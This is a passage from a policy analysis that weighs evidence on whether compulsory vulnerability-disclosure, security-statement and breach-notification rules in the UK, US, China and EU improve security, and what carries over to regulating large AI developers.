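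Researchers and officials have collected figures on several compulsory schemes, but none of these figures covers the whole chain:

| Duty | A policy or statement exists | Reports arrive | Flaws get fixed sooner | Fewer attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK device rules | Yearly counts since 2018 | No data | No data | No data |
| BOD 20-01 (US agencies) | Required of every agency | Counts since 2021 | Repair times, with no earlier figure to compare | An official estimate of money saved |
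| China's 2021 rule | Not relevant | Indirect signs | Indirect signs | Indirect signs that attacks increased |
| US rules for listed companies | Measures of length and detail | Not relevant | No data | No data |
| US breach-notification laws | Not relevant | Not relevant | No data | Rates of identity theft |

The last two concern public statements and incidents, not reports of vulnerabilities, but they are the closest precedents for a compulsory white paper.

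### Device makers and the UK rules

Each year since 2018, the British security firm Copper Horse has listed makers of popular connected devices from retailers' best-seller pages and checked whether researchers have a way to report a flaw to each one. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give these figures:

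| Year | Share of makers that accept reports |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 (UK duty begins in April) | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share had been growing for years before the law took effect. In 2022 the researchers extended the trend and forecast slightly under 40% for 2025, which is almost exactly what happened. Compared with that forecast, the duty added almost nothing, although the rise from 2023 to 2024 is the largest in the series and, taken alone, could suggest that the law worked.

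Another comparison is more favorable to the law. In 2023 the researchers greatly expanded their list, which lowered the share, and their forecast for 2025 fell below 35%. The actual figure exceeded that forecast by more than five points. Parliament passed the act in 2022, so some companies may also have prepared early, in which case the trend already included part of the law's effect. The yearly totals can't establish whether the law raised the share.

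The contents of the policies are better evidence. The share of makers that had a policy and gave some information on when a reporter would hear back more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the act by name. A general improvement in security is unlikely to have caused such a jump in the one detail the law had just made compulsory.

Because the list covers makers worldwide, including some that may not sell in Britain, Panesar and colleagues also check the most popular brands at particular shops. At UK retailers, the share of those brands with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. It was 100% at Argos, Currys and John Lewis, but only 60% at Amazon's UK site. In the United States, which had no equivalent duty in force, the share rose much more, from 45% to 78%. Part of that increase comes from a new cap of 15 brands per shop,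 which cut Walmart's list from 29 and probably removed obscure brands. The British law could also have raised the American figure, because many makers sell the same products in both countries and may publish one policy for all their customers.

The companies without a policy are mostly in what the researchers call the "long tail" of the market. Only 16 of the 68 makers they added in 2025 had one. A vehicle tracker on Walmart's website had no brand name, so anyone who found a flaw in it would have had nobody to tell. Contacts are easier to find in samples of better-known companies. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* surveyed 75 makers of popular devices and found that 28% lacked an easy-to-find contact, compared with 59% of the makers on the researchers' longer list.

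Some makers also have policies that do not work in practice. Tefal's product manuals give a web address for a disclosure policy, but the page no longer loads. The contact file of Life360, which makes Tile trackers, had expired almost three years before the researchers looked at it. Six of the 199 makers that accept reports explicitly rule out disclosure in their policies.

The people who receive a report may not understand the process, either. In 2018 a researcher warned the City of York Council, through its advertised reporting programme, that its bin collection app exposed other users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence. Panesar and colleagues don't count how many reports companies receive or measure how quickly they fix flaws, so the effect of the UK rules on security remains unknown.

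### Reports to US agencies

Figures on what happens after a policy exists come from the US government. To help civilian agencies carry out BOD 20-01, CISA opened a shared platform for receiving reports in July 2021. SC Media's *CISA public researchers tipped feds to 1300 valid vulnerabilities last year* gives the totals to the end of 2022, and CyberMaterial's *CISA Remediates 870 Vulnerabilities in 2023* (2024) gives those for the following year:

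| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency programmes on the platform | 40 | 51 |
| Submissions | 4,091 | 7,058 |
| Valid reports | 1,330 (32.5%) | 1,094 (15.5%) |
| Fixed | 1,119 (84% of valid reports) | About 870 (80%) |

Outsiders submitted more than 1,300 valid reports through the channel in 18 months, and CISA classed 192 flaws as critical. Some of the finders might have contacted an agency anyway, but they would have had to work out whom to write to and whether they risked prosecution.

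Most of the growth in 2023 came from invalid reports. Submissions rose from about 227 a month to 588, while valid reports rose only from 74 to 91, roughly in line with the number of agencies. Agencies received about 117 invalid reports each that year. They could cope partly because a contractor sorted the reports first. According to CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023), the bug bounty company Bugcrowd triages each submission before the agency validates it. Sheire, who ran CISA's shared services, wrote in *VDP Platform 2022 Annual Report Showcases Platform's Success* that establishing a policy "wasn't enough" without help to carry it out. The figures therefore reflect a directive combined with a free sorting service, and a duty only to publish a policy might have produced worse results.

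Agencies took 38 days on average to deal with a flaw, well within the 90 days that Project Zero allowed. This doesn't show that the directive sped up repairs, because CISA's published figures include no repair times from before it. An earlier CISA order that already required agencies to fix critical flaws within 30 days could also explain the speed. The average presumably excludes the 211 valid reports that were still open.

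CISA also estimated that the programme had saved up to $4.35 million in response and recovery costs, or about $3,900 for each flaw fixed, according to The Record's *CISA touts ‘tremendous growth’ in vulnerability disclosure platform*. Nobody observed these savings, which depend on how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. The two rediscovery studies of 2017 disagreed on that question.

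### China's rule on reporting to the state

China's 2021 rule requires companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, compared entries from before and after the rule in a public vulnerability database run by China's national emergency response centre. The database's section on industrial control systems, the computers that operate factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022, the rule's first full year. The total for the whole database also fell significantly.

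The rule explains some of this, because it generally forbids publication before a patch exists, but that should only delay publication. The ministry has to pass its reports to the response centre, so the missing flaws should have appeared in the database once the makers had fixed them. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry isn't passing the reports on to the makers of industrial systems. At least one foreign company that sent its own flaws to the ministry said it got no reports in return and was receiving far fewer from China than before. If Cary and Del Rosso are right, the duty made flaws in those products less likely to be fixed.

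One company's experience and one year of data can't prove this. Researchers may have stopped using the older, voluntary database once they also had to deal with the ministry's compulsory one. Other factors could also have reduced reports from China to foreign companies. In 2017 the government stopped researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been showing manufacturers the flaws in their products. An earlier Atlantic Council study found that, before the rule, some Chinese firms reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist.

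Critics feared that the state would use the reports to attack others. Cary and Del Rosso traced one possible route, through the response centre, which shares its database with partners that include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and called this a "likely" result of the rule. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) stated that the security ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

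The ministry had been collecting flaws long before 2021. It runs a separate database whose 151 private partners must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying publication of the most serious entries so that its hackers could use them. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* now attributes China's stock of secret flaws to the reporting rule and to state-backed contests, incentives and contractors. The rule probably increased the supply, but nobody outside the government can say by how much. Microsoft had less than a year of data when it made the connection.

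Companies have reason to take the reporting duty seriously. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the Log4Shell vulnerability to it. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the ministry may have relied on either the new reporting rule or a contract clause.

The system may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports, they can write rules to detect an attack before the software has a patch. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have this access.

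### The EU's new platform

The EU's platform for reporting exploited flaws has been in use only since September 11, 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect on repairs or attacks. Even a full year of reports will be hard to interpret, because a rising number could mean that attackers are busier, that manufacturers are detecting more attacks, or that more manufacturers are obeying the law.

The dates on the notices will be more informative than the number of notices. The time between a manufacturer's early warning and its final report gives a rough upper limit on how long each exploited flaw took to repair. ENISA could publish the median of these times without naming any product. Nobody has an equivalent figure from before September, so the first year's median would mainly serve as a baseline for the duty to fix flaws, which begins in December 2027.

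The 2025 count of device makers with disclosure policies can serve as a baseline for judging the effect of the Cyber Resilience Act. Panesar and colleagues expect the act to cause a significant increase. They forecast that about 43% of makers would have a policy in 2026 on the existing trend, so only growth well beyond that would be evidence of the act's effect.

### Security statements by listed companies

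The closest precedent for a compulsory white paper is a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It requires listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed 3,440 of these statements from 2024, the first year of reporting.

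The average statement had 739 words. Summaries written by a language model, used to estimate how much of each statement was padding, were on average 59% shorter. Concrete details such as names, dates, numbers and particular systems made up about 5% of the words.

A passage from AT&T's statement of February 2024 is typical of compulsory disclosures. It describes a board committee that oversees security and an office "comprised of a large team of highly trained security professionals". Two months later, attackers copied records of customers' calls and texts from an AT&T workspace on an outside company's cloud platform. The passage would not have helped a reader judge how well AT&T protected that workspace.

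The rule led companies to write new text, not just move existing passages from elsewhere in their reports, and the change was greatest at those that had previously written little about security. But companies that had suffered attacks were no more specific than others. Companies whose annual reports contained more legal language, a sign of exposure to lawsuits, wrote shorter and vaguer statements.

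Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no link between the length or detail of a company's cybersecurity statement and movements in its share price or trading volume. Analysts didn't ask measurably more questions about cybersecurity on calls with executives. This may mean that the statements are uninformative, but investors may also have learned the important facts from earlier announcements. Companies may have left out details to avoid helping attackers, in which case vague wording isn't a sign of poor security. The industry experts they interviewed thought the main benefit was that companies had to document their own arrangements properly, which neither share prices nor the wording of the statements would reveal.

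The SEC first issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks in 2011, years before the rule. In *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, Adams and Moore (2025) cite research finding that companies' descriptions of their risks predicted later incidents less well after that guidance. Adams and Moore attribute this to regulators applying pressure without rigid requirements, which led companies to write more without revealing more. But other research they cite found that longer disclosures do reflect greater awareness of the risks.

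The same 2023 rule set the four-day deadline for reporting material cyber incidents. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2025) counted 26 companies that had filed such reports by February 2025. Many of the early reports stated that the incident had no material effect, so readers wondered why the companies had filed them. In May 2024 the SEC clarified that companies should report such incidents under a different, voluntary heading. By May 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), 29 companies had used the compulsory heading and 50 the voluntary one. If the two counts are comparable, only three more companies had used the compulsory heading in 15 months. The SEC's clarification is a more likely reason for this slowdown than a sudden fall in serious attacks.

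The early notices contained little detail. Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024) reported that BreachRx, a company that sells incident-response software, reviewed 71 filings and found that 52% contained only boilerplate. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) describes a law firm's report, which found that under 10% of disclosed incidents came with a description of their material impact. Four days is a short time to understand an attack, and Ervine (2025) notes that half of the companies later amended their notices with more information. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent notices gave more detail about the affected systems and stolen data, especially under the compulsory heading.

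### Breach notices and identity theft

Only the research on breach-notification laws tests whether compulsory disclosure reduces harm to the public. These laws make organisations warn people whose personal data has leaked. California's law came first, and the other states followed between 2003 and 2018, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used half-yearly data on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, with 800 observations across the 50 states. They tested whether theft fell in a state after it passed a law, relative to other states, after removing permanent differences between states and changes that affected the whole country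 at once.

Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft because counting breaches would have misled them. In a working version of the study, they explain that companies start reporting breaches when a law forces them to, so the number seems to rise even if security improves. They proposed two ways the laws could reduce theft. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and companies can invest in security to avoid having to send one.

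The result is fragile. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the 2008 draft, which used data to 2007, estimated a reduction of only about 2%. This was not statistically significant, though Shostack objected to headlines that treated the finding as proof that the laws had failed. The working version, with two more years of data, estimated a reduction of 5.7%.

A state worried enough about identity theft to pass a law may have taken other steps against fraud at the same time, which could also explain the study's result. But the study may also understate the effect. The laws apply according to where the customer lives, so a national retailer that improved its security because of California's law would also have protected customers in states with no law.

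Later studies disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no decrease over the longer term in the misuse of stolen data. They describe these results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning the data were good enough to detect any effect large enough to matter. The finding on breach numbers has the weakness that Romanosky and colleagues warned about, but the finding on misuse is harder to dismiss.

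Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests that the answer depends on what a law contains. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states whose earlier rates of identity theft had followed a similar path. The estimated effects on FTC complaints were:

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
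| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | About 10% fewer |
| Duty that also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Duty to send notices even when the risk of harm is low | About 5% more |

The basic duty's effect is close to the 2011 estimate, but both studies use FTC complaints, so a flaw in those data would affect both. The increase from low-risk notices may occur because people who receive too many start to ignore them. Notices may also remind people to complain to the FTC, which would increase reports without any rise in theft.

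*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers punish a company after a breach, since fear of lost sales is supposed to make companies invest in security. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. The study compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If angry customers had switched, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost sales relative to the others, but there was no sign of that in the ten weeks after the news broke.

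The estimate for sales is imprecise enough to be consistent with a loss of 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. These results are compatible with those of the 2011 study, which Telang also worked on. Notices could reduce theft by leading people to protect themselves, even if companies lose few customers.

### What carries over to a few large AI developers

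The UK rules succeeded most clearly in getting companies to publish a policy, but that matters least for the largest AI developers, which already have one. Makers of connected devices for businesses are in a similar position, since 92% had a policy in 2025 even though the UK rules cover consumer products. For the largest AI developers, any gain would have to come from what the policies contain. The British experience with response times suggests that companies will add a particular item when the law names it. The SEC's experience suggests that they will answer broad questions with broad language, especially if they fear lawsuits. Requiring AI developers to disclose the date and scope of their last outside security test would probably reveal more than asking how they approach security.

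Who produces the information also matters. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study which found that publishing restaurants' hygiene quality raised inspection scores and reduced food-borne illness. Health inspectors had judged the kitchens, and diners could use the results to choose where to eat. In the statements the SEC requires, companies describe themselves in their own words, so readers get neither an independent judgment nor results they can use to choose between companies. An outside audit with comparable results would be closer to the restaurant case.

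The federal figures also apply to an AI developer's websites and servers, where the developer can expect several useless reports for every valid one and has the resources to sort them. The figures are of little use for jailbreaks, because an average repair time of 38 days is meaningful only when a flaw has a definite fix.

Breach-notification laws are a good precedent for leaks of users' data, since people can act on the warning, for example by freezing their credit. They are a poor precedent for stolen model weights, because the people likely to be harmed don't know it and have no equivalent way to protect themselves. Kesari's finding on regulators may be more relevant, because an authority that learns of a theft can warn other developers and investigate the cause.

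China's experience is a stronger warning for AI than for ordinary software. By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed about three times as many flaws found by Anthropic's models alone as the security ministry requires each year from its 151 partners combined. If a government required AI developers to hand over every unfixed flaw, a few companies could give it more than the ministry requires from all its partners.

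The statistical methods don't carry over to AI developers. Suppose ten developers have 20 serious security incidents a year between them. A 6% reduction, the size of the effect in the 2011 study, would prevent about one, while chance would typically move the total up or down by four or five. Nobody could detect such an effect within a few years. But with so few companies, a regulator can read every statement and follow each developer over time, which would be impractical with 3,440 companies or 491 device makers.

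Measuring the duty's effect requires figures from before it begins, which CISA's reports lack. New York's new office could ask each large developer how many valid reports it received in 2026 and how long the repairs took. Developers could still answer in 2027, but only if they have kept the records.
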